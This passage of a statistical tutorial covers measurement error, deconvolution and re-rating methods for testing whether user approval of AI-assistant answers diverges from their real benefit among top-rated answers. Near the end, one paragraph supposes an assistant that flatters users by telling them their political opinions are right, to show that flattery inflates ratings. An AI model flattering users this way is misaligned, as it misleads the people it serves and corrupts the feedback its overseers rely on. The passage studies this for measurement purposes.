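Other critics objected that a deliberately conservative estimate is still biased. They also pointed out that studies of applicants and of employees find similar uncorrected validities, which would be surprising if range restriction affected one kind of study much more than the other. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, welcomed the lower figures but called it dubious to use corrected validities for selection at all.

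The dispute is sharpest over cognitive ability tests. The old figure of 0.51 comes from a 1983 analysis by John Hunter, who estimated that the standard deviation of employees' scores was only 0.67 of the full standard deviation. Sackett and colleagues calculate that firms would have had to hire very selectively on a nearly identical test to produce that ratio, and they report a ratio of 0.94 in 264 later studies. Critics reply that Hunter calculated his ratio from the standard deviations of the actual samples. The later ratio makes 0.51 look too high, but 0.31 may be too low because it isn't corrected for any range restriction.

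The team could easily make the same mistake. In the noise world, the standard deviation of ratings in the top 1% is 0.31 times that of all ratings. Applying that group's correction to a random sample of answers would raise the correlation from 0.50, which was already correct, to 0.88. Before using a correction factor or a reliability, the team should check that the estimate comes from the same kind of answers, raters and selection as the data being corrected.

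### A bend at the top

A good reliability estimate for all answers can still mislead the team about the top group. In the noise world, ratings and outcomes correlate at 0.18 within the top 1%, and Spearman's formula with the overall reliabilities of 0.5 corrects this to 0.36. If the team uses reliabilities estimated within the group, it gets 0.71. Both results suggest misalignment, although approval and benefit agree perfectly. The formula fails because the errors are no longer classical after selection. Among answers that all have very high ratings, the less beneficial ones generally have larger positive rating errors. Two new ratings of each top answer would avoid this problem.

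A corrected slope for all answers also can't show whether approval and benefit really diverge at the top. With 3% careless raters, the fitted slope and the reliability are both 0.58, so dividing one by the other gives a corrected slope of 1.00. This correctly shows that approval and benefit agree overall, but expected benefit still falls from 1.98 to 0.95 between ratings of 3 and 4. If the team also divided this local slope by 0.58, it would change from −1.03 to −1.8, exaggerating the false bend.

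A team that corrects only the slope can also miss a real divergence. Suppose benefit equals stable approval up to a value of 2 and then stops rising, so that users overrate the best-liked 2% of answers. The corrected slope would be 0.98. With a standard error of 0.06, the team couldn't distinguish this from 1, so it would miss the divergence in the answers it cares about. To tell a real bend in the curve from one caused by noise, the team needs to know how the noise is distributed as well as how large it is, and to correct the whole curve.

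## Recovering the whole curve by deconvolution

The corrected slope can be 1 even if the curve bends among the best-liked 2% of answers. To see the bend, the team has to use deconvolution, which undoes the effect of noise at every rating level.

Noise scatters the ratings of answers with a stable approval of 2 around that value, and it does the same at every other value. The histogram of ratings adds up all these scatters, so it is wider and smoother than the histogram of stable approval. If the team knew the shape of the scatter, it could look for the distribution of stable approval that would produce the observed histogram once the noise is added.

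Repeated ratings reveal the shape of the noise distribution. Subtracting one rating of an answer from another rating of the same answer cancels the stable approval and leaves only the difference in noise. A thousand such differences show how often the noise is small, moderate or very large.

### Why the calculation uses waves

The mathematics is simpler if we describe a histogram as a sum of waves. The characteristic function of a rating R measures how strongly its distribution follows a wave whose peaks are 2π/t apart:

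φ_R(t) = E[e^(itR)] = E[cos(tR)] + i E[sin(tR)].

Small values of t capture the broad shape of the distribution and large values capture fine detail. Together, the values at all t determine the distribution completely. Since R = A + e, and stable approval A and noise e are independent,

φ_R(t) = E[e^(itA)] × E[e^(ite)] = φ_A(t) × φ_e(t).

Noise therefore multiplies each wave by a factor φ_e(t), and dividing by that factor restores the wave. For two ratings of the same answer,

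E[cos(t(R₁ − R₂))] = E[cos(t(e₁ − e₂))] = |φ_e(t)|²,

so the team can estimate the factor from rating differences alone.

The division is exact in theory but magnifies sampling error. The table shows what happens in the noise world with ten thousand single ratings, even if the team knows the noise factor perfectly. (As before, figures for the team's answers are calculated from the model.)

| Frequency t | 1 | 2 | 3 |
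|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between peaks, in rating points | 6.3 | 3.1 | 2.1 |
| Share of the wave left after blurring, φ_e(t) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| True value of φ_A(t) | 0.61 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Standard error of its estimate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.64 |

At t = 3, the team has to multiply what it observes by 90, and the result is almost entirely sampling error. Every practical method therefore discards or damps the high frequencies, which loses the fine detail they carry.

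### The method of Delaigle, Hall and Meister

Delaigle, Hall and Meister (2008), in *On Deconvolution with Repeated Measurements*, turned this into a working procedure for data with a few ratings per item. For the distribution of stable approval, it runs as follows:

1. For each frequency t, average cos(t(R₁ − R₂)) over all pairs of ratings of the same answer. The square root of the average's absolute value estimates φ_e(t).
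2. Average e^(itR) over all the ratings to estimate φ_R(t).
3. Divide the second estimate by the first, and multiply by a weight that falls smoothly to zero at a chosen cut-off frequency.
4. Turn the result back into a density with the inverse formula, f_A(x) = (1/2π) ∫ e^(−itx) φ_A(t) dt.

The curve of outcome on stable approval needs one more quantity. Let m(a) be the average outcome of answers with stable approval a. If the outcome's error is independent of the rating's noise, then

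E[Y e^(itR)] = E[m(A) e^(itA)] × φ_e(t).

Dividing by the same noise factor as before and transforming back gives m(a) × f_A(a), the outcome curve multiplied by the density of approval. Dividing that by the estimated density gives m(a). If noise alone caused the divergence, m(a) would be the straight line m(a) = a. The equation fails if the same user supplies both the rating and the outcome and their cheerfulness raises both, so the team should use other users' ratings here.

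Rating differences give the size of φ_e(t) but not its direction in the complex plane, so the square root in the first step recovers φ_e(t) only if the noise is symmetric around zero and φ_e(t) is never zero. The noise must also be independent of approval, and at least a fixed share of answers must have two or more ratings.

There is also a condition on smoothness. Suppose φ_e(t) shrinks like t^(−α) as t grows, and φ_A(t) shrinks at least as fast as t^(−β). For Laplace noise, α is 2. If β > α + ½, the method, which estimates the noise from the data, does as well to first order as one that knows the noise distribution and has the same total number of ratings. If β < α, not knowing the noise distribution makes the method converge more slowly. Delaigle and colleagues don't settle what happens for values in between. Normal noise doesn't meet the condition, but recovery is then so slow anyway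 that having to estimate the noise makes no appreciable difference.

Two ratings per answer are enough for all of this. In simulations where the noise variance was a quarter of the signal variance, 250 items rated twice gave a slightly smaller median error than 125 items rated four times (0.89 versus 0.96 with Laplace noise, and 1.42 versus 1.55 with normal noise, on the same scale).

Averaging is still useful, because the method otherwise enters every rating separately, with its full noise. In the noise world, 40,000 ratings entered separately can recover waves up to a frequency of about 2.4 before the standard error exceeds the signal. Averaging them in fours, so that each of 10,000 answers has one averaged rating, raises the limit to 2.8, higher than the 2.7 from a million answers with one rating each. Averaging in pairs also provides a way to measure the remaining noise. If noise is symmetric,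 half the difference between two ratings of an answer has the same distribution as the noise in their average, so each pair supplies both a better rating and a sample from its noise distribution.

At high frequencies, the estimated noise factor is mostly sampling error. Delaigle and colleagues replace it there with a formula, (1 + at²)^(−b), matched to the variance and the average fourth power of the noise. This is sensible, but it means that some of the fine detail in the recovered curve depends on an assumed shape for the noise, even though the method is called nonparametric.

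One of their examples has a bend at the top. Seventeen people blew twice into each of two meters that measure how fast they can breathe out. The original analysis found that the meters agreed. After deconvolution, the curve of one meter's reading against the other's climbed steeply and then flattened between 600 and 700, and Delaigle and colleagues took this as a reason to investigate further. Only a handful of the seventeen people can have had readings that high, so the evidence for the flattening is weak. In the other example, which uses brain-scan measurements from 50 patients, the corrected density has small waves in its tails that come from the method rather than the patients.

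### Kotlarski's identity

Rating differences can't reveal skewed noise, such as misclicks that land mostly on five stars. But a pair of ratings contains more information than its difference. An identity that Kotlarski published in 1967 uses the rest:

φ_A(t) = exp( ∫₀ᵗ i E[R₁ e^(isR₂)] / E[e^(isR₂)] ds ).

The noise in the first rating averages zero whatever the second rating is, so the numerator equals i E[A e^(isA)] φ_e(s). The denominator equals φ_A(s) φ_e(s). The noise factor φ_e(s) cancels, so their ratio is φ_A′(s)/φ_A(s). This is the derivative of log φ_A(s), and integrating it gives log φ_A(t). In the noise world the ratio is −s, so φ_A(t) = exp(−t²/2), which is correct for a normal variable with variance 1.

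*Inference based on Kotlarski's Identity* (Kato, Sasaki and Ura, 2018) sets out the usual conditions. Approval and the two errors must be independent of each other, the first error must average zero, and the characteristic function of the second rating must never be zero. Neither error has to be symmetric, and they can have different distributions, as they might if users gave one rating and trained experts the other.

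Third powers give a simple version of the same idea, which the team can use to check for skewed noise. If it measures ratings from their overall mean, then

E[R₁³] − E[R₁²R₂] = E[e³].

This is zero for symmetric noise. If 2% of ratings are misclicks that add 3 points, and the other noise is symmetric, it is 0.51.

The first estimators built on the identity, by Li and Vuong in 1998, assumed that approval and noise both have bounded ranges and characteristic functions that are never zero. Hardly any familiar distribution meets both conditions. *Density deconvolution from repeated measurements without symmetry assumption on the errors* (Comte and Kappus, 2015) drops the assumption of bounded ranges. Its method stabilises small denominators and caps the estimated characteristic function at 1, because no true characteristic function can exceed that limit. Its conditions allow normal distributions,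 mixtures of normals and gamma distributions. The method also estimates the density of the noise, so it could show misclicks that land mostly on five stars.

Capitao-Miniconi, Gassiat and Lehéricy (2024), in *Deconvolution of repeated measurements corrupted by unknown noise*, assume even less about the noise. They require only that the errors in the two ratings be independent of each other and of the signal, but the signal must have light tails. Their theory therefore doesn't cover cases where a few answers are enormously better than the rest, though the method also worked well in simulations with some heavier-tailed signals. The method can't determine the average approval, because adding a point to every answer's approval and subtracting it from every error leaves the ratings unchanged.

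### Confidence bands

A recovered curve needs a uniform confidence band, which contains the entire true curve with a stated probability. Separate margins of error at each point are not enough, because someone who looks along the whole curve for a bend has many chances to find one by luck.

Kato and Sasaki (2017), in *Uniform confidence bands for nonparametric errors-in-variables regression*, derived what they believe were the first uniform confidence bands for an outcome curve when the predictor contains error. They applied the bands to medical costs and body mass index. Two ratings per item are enough for the method if one rating has symmetric noise. But the theory requires noise whose characteristic function falls no faster than a power of t, which includes Laplace noise but excludes normal noise, the most common assumption.

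Kato and colleagues avoid both the symmetry condition and the unstable division. They rewrite Kotlarski's identity as a set of averages that must equal zero for the true density, test candidate densities against them, and keep every one that passes. They then form a band from the lowest to the highest of these densities at each point. The band covers the distribution of approval but not the curve of outcome on approval, which the team cares about most.

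### How little the data can say about the top

Fan (1991) proved in *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problems* that smoother noise makes recovery harder. Normal noise is extremely smooth. If the team assumes only that the density of approval has two bounded derivatives, the error of the best possible estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/log n, where n is the number of answers. Halving the error achieved with 10,000 answers would take 100 million answers with normal noise, compared with about 230,000 with Laplace noise.

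These guarantees are for the worst density that meets the assumption, and a particular density can be easier to estimate. *Empirical Bayes Estimation and Inference via Smooth Nonparametric Maximum Likelihood* (2026) shows that the error can shrink like a power of n even under normal noise if the true values follow a sufficiently smooth mixture of normal distributions. But this faster rate depends on knowing in advance that the distribution has no sharp features, such as a sudden change at the top.

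Some users are more careless than others, so their combined errors may follow a mixture of normal distributions. Fan's 1988 report, *On the Optimal Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Deconvolution Problem*, puts such mixtures in the same class as normal errors, for which deconvolution estimates improve slowly as the sample grows. It also shows that the slow rates apply to the share of items below a given value, which people can usually estimate well from a sample.

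The tail also contains few answers. Out of ten thousand, only a hundred are in the top 1% by stable approval, and the team doesn't know which ones. In the noise world, with a cut-off at frequency 2 and single ratings, the estimated density at the average has a standard error of 0.008, which is small compared with the true density of 0.40. At an approval of 3, the standard error is 0.005, which is larger than the true density of 0.004. The outcome curve is a ratio with this density in the denominator, so the estimated curve is useless at an approval of 3.

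Even a sharp bend in the true curve shows up only faintly when outcomes are plotted against ratings. Suppose benefit in the noise world rose one for one with stable approval up to 2 and then stopped rising. Compared with a straight line, the expected outcome would drop from 1.50 to 1.40 at a rating of 3, and from 2.00 to 1.72 at a rating of 4. The top hundred's average outcome would be about 0.24 lower, or two standard errors if the outcome's error has variance 1.

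Star ratings make deconvolution harder still, because most of the theory assumes continuous ratings and noise independent of approval. An answer with a stable approval of 4.9 stars can't get a rating more than 0.1 above that, but it can get one 3.9 below, so its noise differs from that of a three-star answer. Anarat, Krutmann and Schwender (2026), in *A Nonparametric Statistical Method for Deconvolving Densities*, warn that deconvolution generally fails to recover the true density when the error depends on the true value. To deal with large noise, their method raises the ratio of characteristic functions to a power, which damps the high frequencies. If the power is too high, the estimate moves towards a normal curve, which would smooth away anything unusual at the top.

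### Assuming a shape

The usual solution is to make more assumptions. *Two Modeling Strategies for Empirical Bayes Estimation* (Efron, 2014) starts from a list of possible true values and a table P of the probability of each rating for each true value. If g is the share of items with each true value and f is the share with each rating, then f = Pg. This suits star ratings because the noise in P can differ between a 4.9-star answer and a three-star one.

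A five-level star scale gives only four independent shares, so single ratings can determine at most four features of g, even if P is known exactly. Two ratings per answer give fourteen independent shares if the order of the two ratings is ignored.

Efron also shows that some quantities take far more data to estimate than others. In his example, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and the observed value is 2.5. Estimating the average true value behind such an observation, with a standard error of 10%, takes 1,936 observations. Estimating the chance that the true value is zero or less takes 187 million, though it would take only 25,600 if the true values could be seen directly. Fitting a smooth curve to the observed values first reduces the 187 million to about 150,000, but introduces some bias if the curve is wrong. The team can therefore estimate the average approval behind a rating of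 4 with far less data than the share of such answers that are really below average.

Efron's later paper, *Empirical Bayes deconvolution estimates* (2016), assumes instead that the distribution of true values is smooth. The method models the distribution's logarithm as a flexible curve with a few coefficients and chooses them to make the observed ratings as likely as possible, with a penalty on large coefficients to prevent wild shapes. It takes the noise distribution as given, so the team would first estimate that from rating differences. Narasimhan and Efron provide software for the method in *deconvolveR*. According to *Confidence Intervals for Nonparametric Empirical Bayes Analysis* (2019), Efron found that the estimates remain practical but become biased when the true distribution doesn't fit the assumed family.

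An older alternative, maximum likelihood without any smoothness assumption, estimates the distribution as a few separate spikes. Koenker (2017), in *Bayesian deconvolution*, informally compared this method with Efron's. He found Efron's better for smooth distributions and the older one better when the true values are discrete. Both seemed better than the wave-based methods when noise was normal. For continuous approval, Efron's smooth prior is probably the best starting point.

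### The careless-rater data

A parametric mixture goes furthest, by giving both noise and signal a definite form. Return to the case where 3% of ratings come from careless users, and suppose the team has re-rated a random 1,000 answers. It assumes that a share p of ratings have noise with a large standard deviation c, and the rest have noise with a small one, s. The difference between two ratings then comes from one of three normal distributions:

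- both users careful, with probability (1 − p)² and variance 2s²
- one careful and one careless, with probability 2p(1 − p) and variance s² + c²
- both careless, with probability p² and variance 2c².

The team finds the values of p, s and c that make the observed differences most likely. About 59 of the 1,000 pairs would involve a careless user, so the team can't estimate p to better than about 13%, or c to better than about 9%.

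The team then fits the distribution of stable approval to all ten thousand first ratings, accounting for this noise. Together, the noise model and the fitted distribution give the probability that any rating came from a careless user and the range of approval that could have produced it. Finally, the team proposes a curve relating outcome to approval, either straight or with a few bends, and calculates the average outcome the curve implies at each rating. It adjusts the curve until these averages match the observed ones as closely as possible.

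The table shows the curves the team would find with unlimited data in two cases. In one, careless users cause the large errors. In the other, every user is careful, but 3% of answers have an equally large stable gap. The distribution of first ratings and outcomes is identical in both.

| Rating or approval | Average outcome by first rating, both cases | Outcome by stable approval, careless users | Outcome by stable approval, stable gap |
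|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.55 | 2.00 | 1.91 |
| 3 | 1.98 | 3.00 | 2.03 |
| 4 | 0.95 | 4.00 | 0.49 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 5.00 | 0.30 |

Correcting for noise removes the bend when users are careless. With a stable gap, however, the rating differences contain no large errors, so noise can't explain the extreme ratings, and the corrected curve bends even more sharply than the raw one.

However, the values of 4.00 and 5.00 in the careless case come from extending the assumed straight line beyond the data. Among ten thousand answers, only 13 or 14 would have a stable approval above 3, and probably none would be above 4.

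### Checking that the form doesn't decide the result

Several different forms can fit the bulk of the ratings equally well but give different results at the top, so the team should repeat the analysis with other plausible forms. It could replace the two-part noise with a Student t distribution, replace the normal distribution for approval with Efron's smooth prior, and vary the number of coefficients in that prior. The team should then compare the number it wants to report, such as the predicted average outcome of the top hundred, across these forms. If that number is 1.1 under one form and 1.9 under another, and both fit the rating differences, the team should report that range.

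Simulation can show whether the method would detect a bend. The team generates artificial data from its fitted model, with either a straight outcome curve or one that levels off at 2, and analyses both kinds exactly as it analysed the real data. If the two results usually look alike, a straight line in the real data can't show whether the true curve levels off at the top.

The most direct check is to rate the top group again, because this tests the model's predictions at the top, where they matter. In the careless-rater data, about 105 answers have first ratings above 3, and those ratings average 4.7. A model with normal noise and the correct reliability of 0.58 predicts that new ratings of these answers will average 2.74, while the two-part model predicts 1.11. With one new rating per answer, the standard error of the average would be less than 0.2, so about a hundred ratings would be enough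 to reject the wrong model.

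## Testing whether a gap remains after noise is accounted for

New ratings of the top group can expose a wrong noise model. The team can also compare them with the group's outcomes to see directly whether approval and benefit diverge there, which requires no noise model.

### Rating the top group again

The team takes the hundred answers with the highest first ratings and gives each one to a new user who doesn't know the first score. Write R₁ = A + e₁ for an answer's first rating and R₂ = A + e₂ for its second, and let S stand for the answer's selection into the top group. Then

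E[R₂ | S] = E[A | S] + E[e₂ | S] = E[A | S].

The term E[e₂ | S] is zero because the noise in the second rating averages zero and is independent of A and e₁, which determined the selection. The average second rating is therefore an unbiased estimate of the group's stable approval. The average first rating is too high because answers with positive noise in that rating were more likely to be selected, which makes E[e₁ | S] positive.

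The proof doesn't depend on how the noise is distributed, so it covers careless users as well as normal errors. It also covers scales with a maximum rating, because stable approval is defined as the average rating users would give on that scale.

If the outcome's error is classical, the group's average outcome estimates its benefit. The average second rating minus the average outcome then estimates the group's stable gap. The table shows three cases for the top 1%. (As before, figures for the team's answers come from the model.)

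| Top 1% by first rating | All error transient | Half transient | None transient |
|---|---|---|---|
| First rating | 3.77 | 3.77 | 3.77 |
| Second rating | 0.50 × 3.77 = 1.88 | 0.75 × 3.77 = 2.83 | 1.00 × 3.77 = 3.77 |
| Average outcome | 1.88 | 1.88 | 1.88 |
| Part of the shortfall due to noise | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0 |
| Part due to a stable gap | 0 | 0.94 | 1.88 |

David Shanks used the same idea in *Regressive research*, with data from 40 people who had practised finding a target on a screen. They then took a test, with four possible answers, of whether they knew where the target would be. On the first half of the test, 14 people scored no better than guessing, so a researcher might have called them unaware. On the second half, their scores rose by 8 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 2 to 14. The scores of people who had done well on the first half fell by 8 points, so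 practice alone can't explain the rise.

The new users must not see the first score. If they saw it and shifted their ratings 30% of the way towards it, the second ratings in the noise world would average 2.45 instead of 1.88, and the team would report a gap of 0.57 that doesn't exist.

The team should also mix the top answers with randomly chosen ones, because users who see only excellent answers may start grading them against each other. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026), which compares preference ratings of text and audio, warns of recency bias, a tendency to prefer the most recent option. Showing each user the answers in a random order keeps this bias from favouring the top group.

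Finally, the user who reports the outcome shouldn't also supply the rating the team selects on, because a good mood could affect both. The team can select on one outsider's rating and collect the second rating from another outsider.

### How large a gap the test can find

If the team collects one new rating for each of a hundred top answers and the outcome error has a variance of 1, the estimated gap has a standard error of about 0.14. The team would detect a gap of 0.40 about 80% of the time. In this model, a gap of that size appears when 21% of the error variance in ratings is stable and the rest is transient.

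The team could instead predict the group's stable approval from its first ratings, using a reliability estimated by re-rating 1,000 random answers. The standard error of the gap would be about 0.15, slightly larger than with 100 well-placed extra ratings. The prediction would also depend on the noise being normally distributed.

A divergence confined to the very best answers is harder to detect. In the earlier example where benefit stops rising at a stable approval of 2, the top hundred answers have an average gap of 0.24, which the test would detect 38% of the time. Collecting four new ratings per answer would raise this to 53%. More ratings of the same hundred answers can't reduce the error in their outcomes, so the team would gain more by adding answers. To detect the gap 80% of the time with one new rating per answer, it would need about 290 answers from the top 1%.

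One new rating per answer is enough for a group average but not for judging individual answers. In *Same Words, Different Judgments*, three or four raters per item were needed for average ratings to be moderately reliable. With about nine raters, reliability was 0.81 for audio and 0.74 for text. The Spearman-Brown formula puts the reliability of a single rating at only about 0.31 for audio and 0.24 for text.

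A non-significant result doesn't show that the gap is zero. Shanks describes a meta-analysis of 67 visual search experiments, none of which had found significant awareness among participants. The experiments had an average power of about 20%. Pooling their results revealed a small but clear effect of 0.16 standard deviations (interval 0.10 to 0.22). The team should therefore report an interval for the gap. If the estimate is 0.10, the interval runs from about −0.18 to 0.38, and whether that is reassuring depends on how large a gap would matter to the company.

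The baseline also affects how much data the team needs. Linden (2026), in *Regression to the Mean-Adjusted Sample-Size Determination*, calculates sample sizes for medical studies that enrol people with extreme first measurements and have no control group. The null hypothesis is the change that regression to the mean would produce, rather than zero change. In one example, scores have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, the two measurements correlate at 0.6, and patients enter the study if they score above 65. Regression alone would lower their average by 7.755 points. A researcher who expects a fall of 8 points would need 9 patients to test it against zero, but 8,661 to detect the 0.245 points that regression doesn't explain.

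Even 8,661 patients wouldn't be enough to establish whether a gap remains, because the calculation treats the correlation as known. If the correlation were 0.587 instead of 0.60, regression to the mean would produce the entire 8-point fall. The formula also assumes that the measurements are normally distributed. A second rating avoids both problems because it measures the regression directly.

### When ratings and outcomes use different scales

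The team can't subtract 7.1 well-being points from 4.4 stars. It could express both in standard deviations, but that would only test the correlation. In the misalignment world, the top 1% are 2.67 standard deviations above average on stable approval and 1.88 on benefit, and the ratio, 0.71, is the correlation. If users overrated every answer by one star, neither the correlation nor the shape of the curve would change. Without common units, the team can test how closely approval follows benefit and whether the curve bends, but not whether approval is too high overall.

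One way to get common units is to repeat the original question at follow-up, as the shopping-assistant experiment did.

Second ratings also make it possible to test for a bend without deconvolution. The team sorts answers into groups by first rating, then plots each group's average outcome against its average second rating. Suppose expected benefit is a straight line in stable approval, a + bA, and the noise in ratings tells us nothing more about benefit. Then, in every group,

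average outcome = a + b × average second rating,

apart from sampling error. The points lie on a straight line whatever the shape of the noise.

The two cases from the deconvolution example, with large errors from either careless users or a stable gap, show the difference.

| First rating | 2 to 3 | Above 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average outcome, both cases | 1.76 | 1.11 |
| Average second rating, careless users | 1.76 | 1.11 |
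| Average second rating, stable gap | 1.92 | 4.44 |

Outcomes turn down when plotted against first ratings, whether the cause is careless users or a stable gap between ratings and outcomes. Plotting outcomes against second ratings separates the two. With careless users, the second ratings fall by the same amount as the outcomes, so the points return to a straight line. With a stable gap, the second ratings stay high while the outcomes fall, so the bend remains.

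The shape of this plot can't reveal a gap proportional to approval, because in the misalignment world the points also form a straight line, with a slope of 0.5. The slope shows the problem if the scales are the same, but otherwise the team has to rely on the corrected correlation.

### Simulating data with noise only

Sometimes the team can't rate the top answers again, or it wants to test something other than an average, such as the top-group overlap. It can then simulate what noise alone would produce:

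1. Estimate the noise from repeated ratings of a random sample of answers, and fit a distribution of stable approval to all the first ratings.
2. Assume a straight relation between stable approval and benefit. To test for any gap, set benefit equal to stable approval. To test only for a bend, use the corrected slope.
3. Draw stable approval for ten thousand artificial answers. Add noise to create ratings, calculate benefit from the assumed line, and add enough scatter to make the outcomes vary as much as the real ones.
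4. Select the top hundred artificial answers by rating and calculate the chosen statistic exactly as for the real data.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 several thousand times.
6. Count how often the simulated result is at least as extreme as the real one. If this happens in 30% of the simulations, noise is a sufficient explanation. If it happens in 0.1%, noise of the assumed kind is a poor one.
7. Repeat the whole procedure with the lowest and highest amounts of noise that the repeated ratings make plausible.

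Hall and Ma (2007) developed a formal version of this test in *Testing the suitability of polynomial models in errors-in-variables problems*. They use deconvolution to estimate the distribution of true values, then simulate data in which the outcome follows a straight line or another simple curve. Their statistic measures how far the corrected data depart from that curve over the whole range. They note that an earlier test checked for only one kind of departure and had no power to detect many others. Similarly, a team that looks only at the average of the top hundred can miss a bend lower down.

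In large samples, the outcome error affects Hall and Ma's test only through its variance, not its shape. The team therefore needs a much better model of rating noise than of outcome noise. For other statistics, such as overlap, the shape can matter too.

In simulations with 50 to 100 observations and normal noise, the test wrongly rejected a straight line 4.3% to 5.3% of the time, close to the intended 5%. When the true curve included a large wave, the test detected the departure from a straight line 72% of the time with 50 observations and 96% with 100. These results are good for small samples, but they came from measurements with a reliability of about 0.80 and a wave that ran through the whole range. A bend among the best 1% of answers would be much harder to detect with single ratings.

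Hall and Ma also show why the last step in the list is useful. They tested whether two measures of the size of 62 Alaskan earthquakes had a straight-line relationship. The noise variance was uncertain, so they tried 0.0049, 0.035 and 0.065. The corrected slope rose from 1.29 to 1.83, but the p-value was never below 43%. They therefore found no evidence of a bend with any of the three estimates.

The estimate in the first step needs a random sample. *When to repeat a biomarker test?* (2026) discusses blood donors who get a second haemoglobin test only if the first result is too low. In such data, half the variance of the differences between tests underestimates the noise, because selection narrows the spread of errors in the first test. If the team used only its top 1% for this calculation in the noise world, it would get a noise variance of 0.77 instead of 1. It would then estimate the reliability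 as 0.61, expect an average benefit of 2.31, and find a false gap of 0.43.

The result also depends on how the noise is distributed. If careless users caused the large errors but the team simulated normally distributed noise, the simulation would predict much better outcomes for the top answers than they really have. The team would then reject noise as the explanation even though noise was the only cause.

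### Choosing the cut-off after seeing the data

Trying several definitions of the top group and reporting the one with the largest gap makes a false positive more likely. Suppose the team has second ratings for the top 8% and tests the top 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 8%, each at the 5% significance level. If noise alone explained the divergence, at least one of the five tests would still find a significant gap about 17% of the time.

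The simplest protection is to choose the cut-off in advance, preferably based on the decision the test will inform. If the company plans to train its assistant on the best hundred answers, the team should test the best hundred. Otherwise, the team can choose the cut-off using half of the answers and run the test on the other half. It can also repeat the search in the simulation by trying the same five cut-offs in every artificial dataset and keeping the largest gap. It then compares the largest real gap with the largest gaps that noise produces.

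A cut-off also discards information. *Interindividual Variability in Functional Food Clinical Trials* criticises dividing patients into "responders" and "non-responders" because it reduces statistical power and treats people just above and below the line as different kinds. If the gap grows steadily with approval, the team should use the whole range of ratings and regress the difference between the second rating and the outcome on the first rating. In the half-and-half world, comparing answers above and below the median instead would lose as much information as discarding 38% of the answers. A cut-off is still reasonable if the gap exists only at the top.

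Berman and colleagues warn that correcting a winner's estimated effect for selection bias usually makes the estimate more variable. A company that compares a new version with its current one may then be unable to tell whether the new version is better. The team can't avoid this problem by testing for a gap with uncorrected first ratings, because it needs to remove their bias.

### Errors that new raters repeat

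If all users like confident answers, a second rating from new users will repeat this error, and the test will count it as stable approval. This is correct if the aim is to test whether approval and benefit diverge, because a shared preference can make them diverge.

Testing with new users can miss flattery, because users may not all like the same flattering answer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite an analysis of human preference data in which people tended to prefer answers that matched the user's views. Suppose an assistant tells each user that their political opinions are right. The original users rate these answers highly, but new users with other opinions don't. If such personal liking accounts for half the error variance in the noise world, new users' ratings of the top group average 1.88, the same as its benefit, so the test finds no gap. If the original users rated the group again before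 learning the outcome, their ratings would average 2.83.

The company may care about this difference, since it shows that people overrate answers written to please them. But a second rating from the same user also repeats that user's general leniency and harmless tastes. To isolate the effect of flattery, the team could show the same answer to users who share the original user's opinion and to users who don't, and compare both sets of ratings with the outcome.

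Errors shared by one pool of raters but not by others are the hardest to classify. Suppose the first ratings come from contractors at one company, whose training taught them to reward long answers. This shared preference has variance 0.4, and the remaining noise has variance 0.6. In the top 1%, new ratings from the same contractors would average 2.64, while ratings from people outside the pool would average 1.88. The first figure measures the contractors' stable approval and the second measures everyone else's, so the team has to decide whose approval it means before it can say whether there is a gap. For an assistant that serves the public, the second figure is the relevant one.

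One new pool of raters may not be enough, because its raters will share some preferences. Suppose these preferences shift the top group's average rating by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.3. The average from a single pool then has a standard error of at least 0.3, however many raters are in it. Averaging across four independent pools reduces this part of the error to 0.15.

Sessions can cause the same problem. If everyone rates the top answers on the day after an outage, their shared annoyance lowers the second ratings and could hide a gap. The team should spread the ratings over several days and include random answers in each session. The random answers show whether a session was harsh on everything, but not whether it was harsh only on certain kinds of answer, such as long ones. To detect that, the team has to compare ratings of the same answers from different sessions or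 pools.

### When splitting the data doesn't help

Rating the top group again is a form of sample splitting, which uses one part of the data to select the top group and another part to evaluate it. This removes selection bias when the second part contains real measurements, but it can fail when that part contains values supplied by a model.

*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies companies and agencies that use a predictive model to choose an action and a second model to estimate how well that action would work. The paper gives a simple counterexample to some researchers' assumption that training the second model on separate data removes the bias in that estimate.

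Suppose the company can set how encouraging its assistant is, on a scale from 0 to 1. Benefit rises steadily from 0 to 10 as the setting goes from 0 to 0.98, then drops back to 0 at a setting of 1. The company has tried all settings equally often, and fits a straight line through zero to the results. The fitted line is

predicted benefit = 9.9 × setting.

The line explains about 92% of the variation in benefit, but at a setting of 1, where its prediction is highest, the company expects a benefit of 9.9 and gets 0. If the company splits a large dataset in half and fits a line to each half, the two lines are almost the same. Comparing them won't reveal the mistake, because both have the same wrong shape.

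A model of the right form can also fail. Suppose keen users do better than others with either of two assistants, and the choice of assistant makes no difference. If nearly all past users had the second assistant, the data contain little evidence about whether keenness helps everyone or only people with that assistant. Ridge regression, a common method that keeps coefficients small, splits the effect about equally between the two explanations. The model then recommends the first assistant to less keen users and predicts an average gain of about 0.2 times the effect of one standard deviation of keenness. The true gain is zero, and a model trained on a separate sample makes the same error.

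Bastani and colleagues also simulated assigning refugees to 43 American locations, with outcomes set so that no assignment could raise overall employment. Using a prediction method from an earlier study, they still found an apparent gain of around 60%. They evaluated the assignments with the same model or with models trained on resampled versions of the same data. The simulation therefore shows how large the bias can be, but the evidence about separate samples comes from the two theoretical examples. They stress that the simulation doesn't prove that real refugee assignments were ineffective.

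Bastani and colleagues reviewed 55 papers from the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven decisions, and 53 estimated those gains from a model's predictions. Weighting measured outcomes from a randomised trial avoids the bias, but when there are many possible actions, few cases are relevant and the estimate is very uncertain.

The team's test avoids this problem as long as people supply the second ratings and the outcomes are real. It would no longer do so if the team replaced the new users with a reward model trained on earlier ratings, or filled in missing outcomes with predictions. A model that overestimates the benefit of confident answers would do so in both halves of the data, and the top group would contain many such answers.

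### What each pattern of results supports

In the table, ratings and outcomes are assumed to share a scale unless otherwise noted. "Second ratings" come from new users who didn't see the first score.

| Result for the top group | Verdict | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Second ratings fall to the level of the outcomes, with a narrow interval around zero | Noise explains the shortfall | Average more ratings before ranking answers |
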